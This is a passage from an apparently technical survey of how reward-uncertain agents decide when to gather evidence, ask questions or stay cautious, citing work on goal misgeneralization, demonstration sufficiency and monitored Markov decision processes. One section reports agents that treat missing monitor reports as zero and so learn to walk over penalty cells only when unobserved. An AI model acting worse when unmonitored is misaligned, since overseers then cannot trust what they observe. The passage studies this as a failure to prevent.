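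The mix lets an agent act without settling the ambiguity. But if goal 1 is the right one, the agent wastes half its effort for as long as it runs, and it can't discover this by splitting its effort. One reliable answer about which goal is right would raise its true reward from 50 to 100.

The agent also needs something it can divide in order to compromise. Suppose it must either press a button or leave it alone. Pressing it is worth 100 under the first goal and 1 under the second, and leaving it alone is worth 1 under the first and 100 under the second. Either way, the plain sum is 101 and the sum of logarithms is 4.61. The agent could choose at random with equal odds, which gives both goals the same expected reward, but the outcome would still be worth 100 under one goal and 1 under the other. No mix that treats the goals equally can do better, because the agent has no option that is reasonably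 good for both.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raises a similar objection. The goal of someone who wants a high bank balance could be extrapolated as always wanting one, or as wanting a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, the two extrapolations have nothing in common to trade off. Armstrong agrees that the method doesn't really work for "strictly antagonistic" values and calls it "more a placeholder than a full method". He would ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at one. That deals with arbitrary reversals, but not with cases where the evidence supports two opposed goals.

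### Training on levels that separate the goals

Designers can also try to remove the ambiguity during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary to search for levels where the agent does badly. The reward function is fixed, and the regret depends on the level instead.

In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" earns almost the same reward as "go to the cheese". Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, and missing it lowers the reward by at most 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 per level on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best average reward, it may stop while the mouse still always goes to the corner. An adversary that presents only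 levels with the cheese elsewhere can raise this average loss, called regret, close to 1, so training has to continue until the mouse goes to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for the best average reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever levels that separate the two goals are rarer than the tolerance. They also prove that an agent within the tolerance of the smallest possible maximum regret comes within that tolerance of the best reward, whatever mixture of levels it later meets. Maximising the worst reward doesn't give the same protection, because if no agent can earn much reward in some level, that level sets the worst case whether or not the agent goes for the cheese.

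The experiments used three kinds of maze, with separating levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training supply. With ordinary training, the agent learned the wrong goal in two of the mazes until the share reached about 10%, and in the third until it reached about 1%. Of the two adversaries tested, one stored and replayed the levels with the highest regret, and the other also edited those levels to make similar ones. In the maze with the cheese usually in the corner, every version of the adversary led the agent to learn the right goal at a share of 1%, where ordinary training still failed. When the editing adversary was given the best possible score for every level, the agent learned the right goal in all three mazes even at 0.001%.

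In practice, an adversary usually has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results. This failed in a maze where the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. Most training levels had more chests than keys, while the separating levels had more keys than chests. The agent rarely earned a high score on the separating levels by chance, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret. Training with the editing adversary then did worse than ordinary training.

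The method also needs separating levels to exist somewhere in training. If the supply contains none, the adversary can't replay one unless its edits create one. The reward in those levels also has to be right. The rewards for cheese and coins are right because the program attaches them to the object wherever it lies. But Alice's reward function gave lava a score by accident, and training on lava levels would have trained her robot to act on that score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels.

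## Tests for whether enough evidence has been gathered

An agent that considers several reward functions possible needs a rule for deciding when it knows enough to act. The simplest rule is a threshold on the probability of harm. If a harmful path reduces reward by 1,000 a day, the walker from the first section should try the unmarked path only when the probability of harm is below 1.96%. That probability starts at 10%. One "safe" answer from a source that is right 90% of the time is enough, because it lowers the probability to 1.2%. If the source is right only 70% of the time, the walker needs three "safe" answers. Each one multiplies the odds of harm by 3/7, so the probability falls to 4.5%, then to 2.0%, which is still slightly too high, and then to 0.9%.

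This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, as they might be if three people had each inspected the path. If the walker instead asks one person three times, and that person may have confused the path with another, the second and third answers add no evidence, because the same confusion would lead the person to say "safe" every time. The probability of harm stays at 4.5%. At that probability, trying the path has an expected total of −16, compared with 10 for staying away. A walker that treated the answers as independent would calculate an expected total of about 21 and take the path.

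Even a small chance of a consistent mistake matters. In the last column of this table, there is a 5% chance that the person calls every path safe. Otherwise, the person makes independent errors 30% of the time.

| "Safe" answers | Harm, independent sources | Harm, one person repeating one judgement | Harm, one person who may always say "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
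| 3 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

In the last column, the probability never falls below 1.96%. After the third answer it starts to rise, because someone who is wrong 30% of the time should have said "harmful" by now even about a good path. A long run of "safe" answers suggests that the person always says "safe". The walker would learn more by asking someone else, or by asking this person about a path it already knows is bad.

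### A robot that judges its own training

A robot that learns a task from demonstrations has a harder version of this problem, because it has to consider a whole range of reward functions. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a test that lets the robot decide for itself when it has seen enough. In the simplest version, a person shows the robot the right action a in one state s at a time. The robot assumes that the person chooses actions with probability

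P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward under r from taking action a and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. As in inverse reward design, β represents the person's skill. If one turn at a fork has a Q-value 2 higher than the other and β is 1, the person takes the better turn 88% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities over all the demonstrations gives P(D | r), and Bayes's rule gives the posterior.

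The robot plans for the single most probable reward function. To find out how badly this plan π could turn out, it draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and computes a normalised regret for each one:

(V(best plan, r) − V(π, r)) / (V(best plan, r) − V(random plan, r))

This is 0 if π is as good as the best plan and 1 if it is no better than choosing actions at random. Without the denominator, a threshold would be hard to interpret, because doubling every reward would double the regret without changing which plan is best.

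The robot then sorts the regrets from smallest to largest. With 100 sampled reward functions, the 95th-smallest regret estimates the level that the true regret has a 95% chance of staying below. The sample could contain too few bad cases by chance, so the robot uses the 99th-smallest instead, which makes it at least 95% confident that it isn't underestimating that level. It declares the demonstrations sufficient once this bound falls below a tolerance ε that the person has chosen. Until then, it asks for another demonstration.

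### How well the test works

Trinh and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds, a driving game, a lunar lander and a continuous world with a lava pit. They varied ε from 0.1 to 0.5 and compared the method with two simpler rules. With the convergence rule, the robot stops collecting demonstrations when its plan stays the same for several in a row. With the validation rule, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its plan matches all of those.

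They scored each rule by its F1 score, which is 1 if the rule never stops too early and never continues when the plan is already good enough. The regret test scored close to 1 in the grid worlds and the driving game at every tolerance. The validation rule's scores there were not significantly different, but the regret test needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer than the regret test but made many more mistakes. A plan can stay the same because the last few demonstrations all conveyed the same information, much as with the repeated "safe" answers.

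Earlier guarantees require far more demonstrations than the regret test. To reach a tolerance of 0.1 in a set of grid worlds, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 1.6 million, and Syed and Schapire's about 3.7 million. The regret test needs so few because it relies on its model of the demonstrator, and the simulated demonstrators always acted optimally. When the researchers added bad demonstrations, the rate at which the robot wrongly declared that it had enough stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were bad.

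Trinh and colleagues also tried the test with 11 people, using a tolerance of 0.3. In the grid world, the robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22% of the states, compared with 45% for the convergence rule and 64% for the validation rule. In the driving game, the figures were 25%, 69% and 60%. About 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving game were suboptimal, but the robot still needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations. The researchers suspect that people chose more informative demonstrations than the random ones used in the simulations. Participants rated the resulting plans 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5 on average, higher than those from the other two rules, but the differences were not statistically significant.

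The robot can also choose the states itself by asking for a demonstration wherever its possible regret is largest. This reduced the number of states it needed by about 13%.

### Where the test ignores the stakes

The regret test has a weakness that the experiments could not reveal. If the unmarked path is harmful, a plan to take it every day has a normalised regret of 2, whether the harm is 20 a day or 1,000, because a larger harm makes the random plan worse by the same proportion. The bound at the 95% level also doesn't depend on what happens in the remaining 5% of cases. At a 3% chance of harm, the bound on regret is therefore zero and the walker may take the path. If the harm is 1,000, the expected total for taking it is −0.6, compared with 10 for staying away. A designer can fix this by raising the confidence level above 98.04%, but has to know the stakes to work out that figure.

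Trinh and colleagues propose a second test that is closer to a conservative agent's problem. The robot compares its plan with a baseline, such as a policy that people know is safe, and stops asking once it is confident of improving on the baseline by a chosen percentage. In the grid worlds and the driving game, the F1 score was 1.00 for a 20% improvement and 0.95 for a 60% improvement. The errors at higher targets came from robots that kept asking although their plans were already good enough. The percentage is relative to the baseline's value, so the test can't use a safe default worth zero, such as standing still in inverse reward design.

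### When asking costs more than it is worth

An agent might also stop asking questions when it would learn too little from the answers to justify the effort. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that shows a person two trajectories and asks which one they prefer. Each question has a penalty, which could represent the person's time or how hard the options are to compare. The robot asks the question with the highest information gain minus penalty, and stops when even the best question scores below zero.

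As in active inverse reward design, information gain is low for questions that the person would answer almost at random. A robot that considered only its own uncertainty might ask whether the person prefers a speed of 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because the question splits the possible speeds evenly, but few people could tell the difference. In simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to fewer wrong answers and faster learning than a popular alternative.

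Bıyık and colleagues prove that their stopping rule is optimal, using the fact that a question reveals less, on average, when the robot has already asked others. In four simulated environments, they found that the rule stopped at nearly the best time, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same for an extended version of the method. But the proof compares stopping with asking a fixed number of further questions, not with plans that depend on the answers. Suppose the rule subtracts 0.05 bits for each question the walker asks, and the walker's source is right 70% of the time. The first question yields only 0.044 bits, so the walker stops immediately. If it instead asked that question, and asked a second only when the first answer was "harmful", the information gained would exceed the amount subtracted by about 0.003 bits on average.

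A bigger problem for a cautious agent is that bits don't measure harm. The walker above stops asking when the probability of harm is still 10%, whether the possible loss is 20 a day or 1,000. The rule determines only when to stop asking, so the walker needs another rule for whether it may act.

Measuring each question by its effect on reward instead has a different problem. With 1,000 at stake, one or two "safe" answers from the 70% source aren't enough to change the walker's choice. So neither of the first two questions is worth anything by itself, and a walker that looked only one question ahead would never start asking. But a plan to ask three times and take the path if all three answers are "safe" raises the expected total by about 3.5.

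### A limit set in advance

In some problems, an agent can work out before it starts how many observations could be useful. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) studies an agent that must move to one of two targets. The agent knows the reward at one target and receives noisy measurements of the reward at the other. Waiting and moving both incur penalties.

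Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. After j measurements, the next one can raise the expected reward of the agent's choice by at most

σ / √(2π j(j + 1))

The value of the next measurement reaches its upper limit only if the agent's current estimate makes the two targets exactly equal. This limit shrinks with every measurement, so it eventually falls below the cost of waiting. In Wang and colleagues' example, σ is 0.5, waiting for each measurement costs 0.05, and reaching either target costs at most 0.0253. They subtract the cost of moving from the cost of waiting because the bound is calculated as if an agent that waits could then collect its reward without paying to move, which favors waiting. The next measurement therefore has to be worth more than 0.0247 to justify the wait. It could be worth up to 0.0267 after seven measurements but only 0.0235 after eight, so the agent can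 ignore everything after the eighth.

By then, the standard deviation of the agent's estimate is still about 0.18, so it may be quite unsure which target is better. It stops because the penalty for being wrong is too small to justify further delay. If the penalty for waiting is no greater than the limit on the penalty for moving, the theorem sets no maximum. The theorem also requires equally noisy measurements with independent errors. A sensor that always reads 0.3 too high would mislead the agent just as the person who repeats one mistake does.

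The agent in this model receives measurements wherever it is, unlike the walker, which learns nothing on the known path. Wang and colleagues also consider measurements that become more accurate as the agent gets closer to the uncertain target. An agent that currently prefers the known reward may then move towards the uncertain target first to measure it more accurately.

### Dropping a hypothesis that fits badly

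None of these rules would help a worst-case planner, which avoids the path as long as the harmful hypothesis has any probability at all. Economists have studied people who make decisions in a similar way. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, model someone who holds several theories and judges each option by the worst of them, but keeps only the theories that explain the evidence reasonably well. A theory h survives if

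P(D | h) ≥ α × (the highest P(D | h′) of any theory h′)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the agent keeps only the best-fitting theory, and the closer α is to 0, the longer the agent stays cautious.

With α at 0.1, the walker drops the harmful hypothesis after three "safe" answers from independent sources that are each right 70% of the time, because that hypothesis then fits the answers 0.079 times as well as the alternative. After one "safe" answer from a source that is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.111, which is above α, so the walker stays cautious even though the probability of harm is only 1.2%. If the walker treats each hypothesis as a separate theory, the test result doesn't depend on how probable harm was at the start. As with the β rule for the pessimistic agent, it also doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be.

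The person repeats the test after every observation, so a discarded theory can return. If the walker's fourth answer is "harmful", the ratio rises to 0.18 and the walker becomes cautious again. This helps only if the walker can still turn back.

Epstein and Schneider also describe ambiguity that never disappears. An urn contains five balls, each black or white. A coin toss fixes the colour of one ball, and an administrator chooses the other four, including at least one of each colour. If the urn stays the same, a person who repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back will learn the proportion of black balls. But if a different administrator replaces the other four balls before every draw, without knowing what happened before, even a person who has learned that the fixed ball is black knows only that the next draw has between a 40% and an 80% chance of being black. More draws won't narrow that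 range, because they provide no information about what the next administrator will choose.

Early evidence can increase the ambiguity about the fixed ball's colour, because a longer sequence of draws allows more possible explanations of what the administrators did. With α at 0.001, the range of probabilities for that colour is wider after 20 draws than after five, although the range eventually shrinks.

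Epstein and Schneider apply the model to people deciding whether to buy shares. As these investors see more returns and become more confident, they gradually put more money into the stock market. Their caution can end because share prices are public, so even someone who owns no shares sees the evidence. But *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* questions whether ambiguity always disappears, even when the urn stays the same. It proposes a different plausibility test, under which ambiguity may persist.

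### Reward functions that predict the same behaviour

More demonstrations can't distinguish between two reward functions that lead a person to behave identically. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) calls this lasting ambiguity partial identifiability and analyses which reward functions remain possible under the most common models of how people choose actions.

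Suppose a person who never makes mistakes takes the unmarked path every day, and the known path is worth 1. The unmarked path could be worth 2 or 3, and no number of demonstrations would show which. While there are only two paths, the unmarked one is the better choice either way. If a third path worth 2.5 opens, the agent's best choice depends on whether the unmarked path is worth 2 or 3.

A demonstrator who makes some mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. Under the model that Trinh and colleagues use, a person whose skill, β, is 1 takes the unmarked path 88% of the time if it is worth 3 and 73% of the time if it is worth 2. The robot could tell these values apart by counting mistakes, but only if it already knew β, because someone with a β of 0.5 would also take a path worth 3 about 73% of the time. The robot therefore has to assume a level of skill to infer the path's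 value from the demonstrations, and if it assumes the wrong level, it will infer the wrong value.

Skalse argues that people's behaviour is too complex for any model of it to be completely right. He therefore works out how far a person can depart from each standard model before that model leads to a false conclusion about their reward function.

The regret test, like the regret tolerance for bound queries, can end with many reward functions still possible. The robot has to repeat the test when the third path opens, and may then need a new kind of evidence.

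### Learning from an evaluator's mistakes

An agent can still learn from a person's consistent mistakes if it knows what causes them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions an experiment in which people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes gave it credit for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the agent knows that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping the ball.

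In one example, a person evaluates computer code. Four features matter: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The person scores four blocks of code, one of which is valid but contains a vulnerability that they don't notice. If they value validity at 1 and a vulnerability at −5, they give that block a score of 1.

A learner that assumes the person saw everything can work out from the other blocks that validity is worth 1. It then concludes that the vulnerability is worth exactly 0, which leaves no ambiguity but is wrong. If the learner knows that the person missed the vulnerability, it recognises that the scores contain no information about vulnerabilities, so even a reward function that favours them would fit. Asking the person to score the same block again would produce another 1.

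The solution is to show the person a fifth block, with a vulnerability they do notice. They score it −4. As the person sees them, this block and the earlier one differ only in the vulnerability, so the vulnerability must be worth −5. The learner can now correct the person's mistake by scoring the earlier block −4 as well.

Lang and Forré prove a general condition for resolving the ambiguity. The learner needs to know which features the person cares about and how strongly the person perceives each one in every example. The ambiguity then disappears if adding and subtracting multiples of these perceptions can reproduce the true features of every possible outcome. In the code example, the first four blocks fail this condition because the person perceives no vulnerability in any of them.

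Prior knowledge can replace some of the examples. In another case, a child's ratings of four stories reveal how much the child likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Three stories are enough if the learner already knows that the child's liking for scariness is exactly the opposite of their liking for moral lessons. If that assumption is false, the learner will still reach a definite answer, but it will be wrong.

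### When the true reward is not on the list

The posterior only compares the reward functions on the agent's list with one another. If the true reward function is missing, the evidence can still raise the probability of a false one towards 100%. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the person use the same features, and the safety proof for the pessimistic agent assumes that the true world-model is on its list.

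Suppose a person shows a household robot how to carry things from room to room, and always walks around the nursery carpet to avoid waking a baby. The robot has a feature for carpet but none for noise near a sleeping baby. It considers two hypotheses: the person dislikes crossing carpets, or doesn't mind. Each detour has a probability of 88% under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, then after five detours the first is more than 20,000 times as probable as the second. Any of the rules above would let the robot stop asking, and it might then take a noisy route across a bare floor beside the cot.

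The agent can detect some of these errors by checking how well its best hypothesis predicts the evidence in absolute terms. Suppose the robot sees ten detours around the nursery carpet and ten walks straight across the living-room carpet. Its posterior is again split evenly between its two hypotheses, but each has predicted only half of the person's choices. If either hypothesis were true, the chance of it predicting so badly would be about 1 in 28,000, so the robot should conclude that both are wrong.

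The validation rule that Trinh and colleagues used for comparison is a check of this kind, since it tests the robot's plan against demonstrations it didn't learn from. They considered the rule inefficient because it uses up demonstrations, but it can reveal that no reward function on the list explains what the person does. They also suggest estimating each demonstrator's skill before training. That would make the robot less confident when someone often departs from its predictions, but if the person cares about something the robot can't represent, the robot could still mistake that concern for carelessness.

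Neither check would have detected a problem after the first five detours, because the false hypothesis predicted all of them. To find the error, the robot had to see the person on a different carpet.

Designers can also have the agent consider more possible reward functions. Lang and Forré propose replacing an exact model of the person's beliefs with a broader one that "covers" it, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. If the evidence removes all the ambiguity in the broader model, the agent's conclusion is correct even though nobody has specified the person's real beliefs. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but haven't tested this. They also show that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Including more possibilities therefore protects the agent from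 settling on a false reward function, but the agent may need more evidence before it can stop being cautious.

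## Rewards that can never be observed

The tests in the previous section all assume that more evidence can reach the agent, but some rewards never produce any. Suppose a household robot learns its chores from its owner's reactions. The owner praises it for cleaning dishes and scolds it for spilling water, but is always out when the robot waters the plants. If the robot spills water while the owner is out and the floor dries before the owner returns, the owner never scolds it. The spill is still bad, because the owner would have objected to it.

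Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe such cases with a model that has two parts. The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, which produces a reward at every step. The monitor is a second process, with its own states and actions, that determines whether the agent sees that reward. In the household, the monitor's state includes whether the owner is at home, and one of its actions might be to ask for feedback. At each step the agent sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that there was no report. The monitor also has a reward of its own, which can represent the cost of being monitored. The agent's task is to maximise

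Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (environment rewardₜ + monitor rewardₜ)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The environment reward counts in full whether or not the agent sees it.

### A missing report is not a reward of zero

An agent that treats ⊥ as zero can learn to avoid being watched. In one example, a round trip between places A and B earns 2 on one leg and −10 on the other, while a round trip between B and C earns 1 and −1. The agent can ask for a report on any move without penalty. If it asks only on the leg worth 2, it will conclude that the round trip between A and B earns 2, when that trip loses 8.

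Parisi and colleagues saw the same thing in small grid worlds, where agents of this kind walked over cells worth −10 when the monitor was off. Agents that ignored every step without a report learned to reach the goal only while monitored, so where they could ask for reports, they kept asking and lost 0.2 reward each time. In all three grid worlds, the agent with the best plan kept a running average of the rewards it had seen and used it whenever a report was missing. Once it had seen the penalty for a cell, it avoided that cell whether the monitor was on or off.

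This solution works if the agent can eventually see every reward and the monitor is truthful, meaning that it reports either the real reward or nothing. The reward for spilling water among the plants fails the first condition, because the agent never sees it and so has no observations to average.

### When permanent caution is justified

Two problems are indistinguishable if the agent would see the same things in both, whatever it did. If one plan is best in all the problems an agent can't tell apart, a hidden reward doesn't matter, as with the crate and the window that the delivery robot never asked about. Otherwise, no algorithm is guaranteed to find the best plan. In that case, Parisi and colleagues suggest planning for the worst case among all the problems the agent can't distinguish from its own.

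The agent assigns the lowest possible reward, r_min, to every reward that is permanently hidden, and then plans as usual. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting plan minimax-optimal. In the paper's example, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent takes the gold every time, even if the chest is there.

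The objection to this rule in the first section was that the walker could have found out about the unmarked path by trying it once or asking. Suppose instead that nobody ever reports the path's reward, even to a walker who takes it daily. At a 10% chance of harm, the path has an expected value of 0.7 a day, against 1 for the known path. Because trying it now teaches the walker nothing, an agent that maximises expected value also stays on the known path forever.

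The two rules lead to different choices when the chance of harm is below 2/23, or about 8.7%, the same threshold as for a walker with one day left. At 5%, the unmarked path has an expected value of 1.85 a day. The agent that maximises expected value takes it every day and never learns whether it was right, while the worst-case planner still avoids it. Parisi and colleagues defend the worst-case plan as a reasonable starting point and say the best way to act under such uncertainty is still disputed.

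Plaut and colleagues' agent never sees its payoffs either, but it has a mentor to copy. While a designer can work out in advance which reward functions the demonstrations will never separate, this agent usually has to discover for itself which rewards are permanently hidden. So it needs a rule for when to stop looking, and it stays cautious after that.

### Searching for a reward that may not appear

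At first, an agent can't distinguish a reward that the monitor never reports from one that the monitor reports one time in 20. If it immediately assumes the worst about both, it will never look for either. Most exploration algorithms instead assume that anything unfamiliar is good until experience shows otherwise. If the reward is always hidden, the agent never gets evidence against that assumption, so it keeps going back. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, avoids both problems by switching between two kinds of episode.

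In an "optimize" episode, the agent pursues its task and assumes r_min for every reward it has never seen. For the others it uses the average it has seen, plus a bonus that shrinks as it gains experience. In an "observe" episode, it sets the task aside and looks for unseen rewards, mainly where a report still seems likely. After n attempts without a report, it takes the chance of getting one to be as high as

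1 − e^(−β/n)

This estimate is the largest chance of success for which n failures in a row would still have a probability of at least e^(−β). If β is 3, that minimum is about 5%, and the estimate falls from 95% after one failure to 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent counts failures separately for each state of the monitor, so failing while the owner is out doesn't make it less likely to try again when the owner is at home.

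The agent looks for every unseen reward without considering how useful the information would be. It includes rewards that couldn't change its plan, so it would investigate the delivery robot's crate and window as well as the rug.

The designer decides how many observe episodes there will be. In the version with a proven guarantee, the number is fixed and they all come at the start. In the experiments, it grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With the base that Kazemipour and colleagues used, 1.005, the schedule works out as follows:

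| Episodes so far | Observe episodes | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly all | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 1,847 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 2,308 | 2.3% |
| 1 million | 2,770 | 0.3% |

This agent never completely gives up, but it looks less and less often.

### The guarantee and the tests

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's plan is within ε of the minimax-optimal value on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithms, that number scales as

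|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that the agent can see at all. If ρ is 5% instead of 100%, the limit is 20 times higher. In a simpler setting, they also prove that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by 100,000. The theorem doesn't suggest practical settings, so they tuned the algorithm by hand.

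The main test was a grid called Bottleneck, with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several cells whose rewards the monitor never reports. The agent can see the other rewards only while the monitor is on, which reduces its reward by 0.2 per step. It turns the monitor on or off by pressing a button. The agent learned to turn the monitor off and reach the treasure without crossing the snake or the hidden cells. It learned this even when the monitor reported rewards only 5% of the time, though learning took much longer.

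Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) introduced the comparison algorithm, Directed-E², in *Beyond Optimism*. It kept visiting the hidden cells because its initial reward estimates for them were random values close to zero, and no observation ever corrected them. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that Directed-E² would eventually avoid the cells if its initial estimates were pessimistic. With such estimates, it still learned more slowly than their algorithm in further tests on the same grid. Their algorithm needed about 30% fewer steps when they gave it a model of the monitor, because the model showed from the start which rewards could never be observed.

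Across 48 other benchmarks, the new algorithm did significantly better than Directed-E² in 43 and about as well in five. An agent can eventually see every reward in those benchmarks, so they test its search but not its permanent caution. In Bottleneck, the hidden cells were worth −10, so the agent's worst-case assumption was correct. The results therefore don't show how much an agent loses by avoiding a hidden reward that is good.

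The search can also do harm. To find out whether the monitor will report a cell's reward, the agent has to enter the cell, and in Bottleneck every visit to a hidden cell loses 10, even though the agent doesn't see the loss. The theorem limits the number of steps on which the agent follows a poor plan, but it doesn't protect against a single step that does irreversible damage.

### Giving up too early

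Kazemipour and colleagues also tested a version of the agent that assumed the worst about unseen rewards and had no observe episodes. This version did well when the monitor always reported, because one visit was enough to tell whether a reward was visible. It failed when the monitor reported 5% of the time, because it gave up on rewards it could have seen with more attempts.

At a 5% reporting rate, an agent that gives up after ten attempts will miss a visible reward 60% of the time. It needs 59 attempts to reduce that to 5%, and 90 to reduce it to 1%. This mistake tends to last, because the agent then assumes the worst about the reward and avoids the place where it might have seen it.

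Kazemipour and colleagues describe choosing when to stop looking as an optimal stopping problem and leave better solutions to future work. The walker's version is small enough to solve. Suppose the unmarked path's reward has an even chance of being permanently hidden. If it isn't, each day on the path has a 5% chance of producing a report. As before, the path has a 10% chance of being harmful, regardless of whether its reward is hidden. A day on the path loses 0.3 on average. A report gains an average of 1.8 for every remaining day, because nine times in ten it lets the walker switch to a path worth 2 more.

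With ten days ahead, a walker that maximises expected value should give up after two failures. With 1,000 days ahead, it should give up after 109 failures, when the chance that a report is still possible has fallen to about 0.4%. But if the path is harmful and its reward is hidden, the walker loses 2,289 over those 109 days compared with taking the known path, and never learns of the loss.

### If the monitor changes or the worst value is wrong

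The model allows the monitor to change in regular ways, as when the owner comes and goes. It doesn't cover a change in the rules, such as the owner installing a camera above the plants. An agent that did all its observing at the start would never discover the camera. By the 100,000th episode, the logarithmic schedule makes only about one episode in 500 an observe episode, and the agent divides those among all the rewards it hasn't seen.

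If the monitor stops reporting a reward that the agent already knows, the agent can keep using the reward's average as long as the task stays the same. A monitor that starts making false reports is more dangerous. If a faulty sensor reports 0 for every spill, the agent will count the reward as seen and stop assuming the worst about it.

The designer also has to supply r_min. The walker needs only a rough figure, because any value below 1 keeps it on the known path. The exact value matters more when the agent has to cross hidden ground to reach something valuable. If the only route to the treasure in Bottleneck went through one hidden cell, and later rewards weren't discounted, an agent with an r_min of −10 would collect the gold bars instead. With an r_min of −0.5, it would go through the cell, expecting a total of at least 0.5. If the cell were really worth −10, the agent's total would be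 −9 in every episode, and it would never observe the reward that caused the loss.

Using one r_min for everything also removes distinctions between hidden rewards. An agent that had never seen the reward for spilling a cup of water or for flooding the kitchen would treat them as equally bad.

### Inferring hidden rewards from visible ones

So far, the agent has learned nothing about the reward in one place from seeing the reward in another. People usually assume that the two are related. For example, an owner who dislikes spills in the kitchen will probably dislike them in the hall. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) let an agent make this kind of inference with a neural network that predicts rewards.

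Their simulated robot waters plants in a 10 by 10 room and sees its rewards only in the left half. Watering a dry plant gives a reward of 1, and watering a wet one gives −1. A strict worst-case planner would stay out of the right half. The robot with the network watered plants properly on both sides, although the problem is unsolvable under Parisi and colleagues' definition.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti in the right half, where watering a cactus gives a reward of -1. The robot never saw that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The network's average squared error was more than two billion times larger for hidden rewards than for visible ones, partly because its error for visible rewards was almost zero.

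To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 networks from different random starting points. The networks' predictions should match for familiar things and may differ for unfamiliar ones. The cautious robot repeatedly draws ten networks at random and improves its plan under the one that predicts the worst result. In this test, plants and cacti grew on both sides of the room, and five new kinds of plant appeared only on the right.

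A robot with a single network watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants on the left. That number varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.0. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the robot watered this kind so often because the code for this kind's appearance was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often than the single-network robot did.

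The cautious robot can therefore act on a reward it never sees, as long as the networks agree that the action is good. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a report, because the networks all learned from the same half of the room. If they all misclassify a cactus as a plant, even their lowest reward prediction will favour watering it.

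## Language-model agents that must ask or act

A person tells an AI agent to "clear out the old files" on a shared drive. The agent is a language model connected to tools for running commands and changing files. The person may want the files deleted or moved to an archive. Each reading corresponds to a different reward function, and both fit everything the person has said. The agent can usually find out what the person wants by asking, unlike the robot that waters plants while its owner is out, which can't learn what the owner would think of a spill. But people use such agents partly to avoid interruptions, so the agent has to work out when a question is worth asking.

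### Delete or archive

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the person meant deletion, and the outcomes have these values:

| Plan | Person meant delete | Person meant archive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Archive | 6 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Get a correct answer, then act | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a person wants some files deleted rather than archived. Deleting them is worth 10 if the agent is right and −100 if it is wrong. Archiving them is worth 10 if the person wanted that and 6 if the person wanted them deleted. The expected value is 4.5 for deleting and 6.2 for archiving, so an agent that can't ask should archive. Deleting is better only if the agent is more than about 96.5% sure. At 95%, a correct answer from the person would raise the expected value from 6.2 to 10, so asking is worth up to 3.8.

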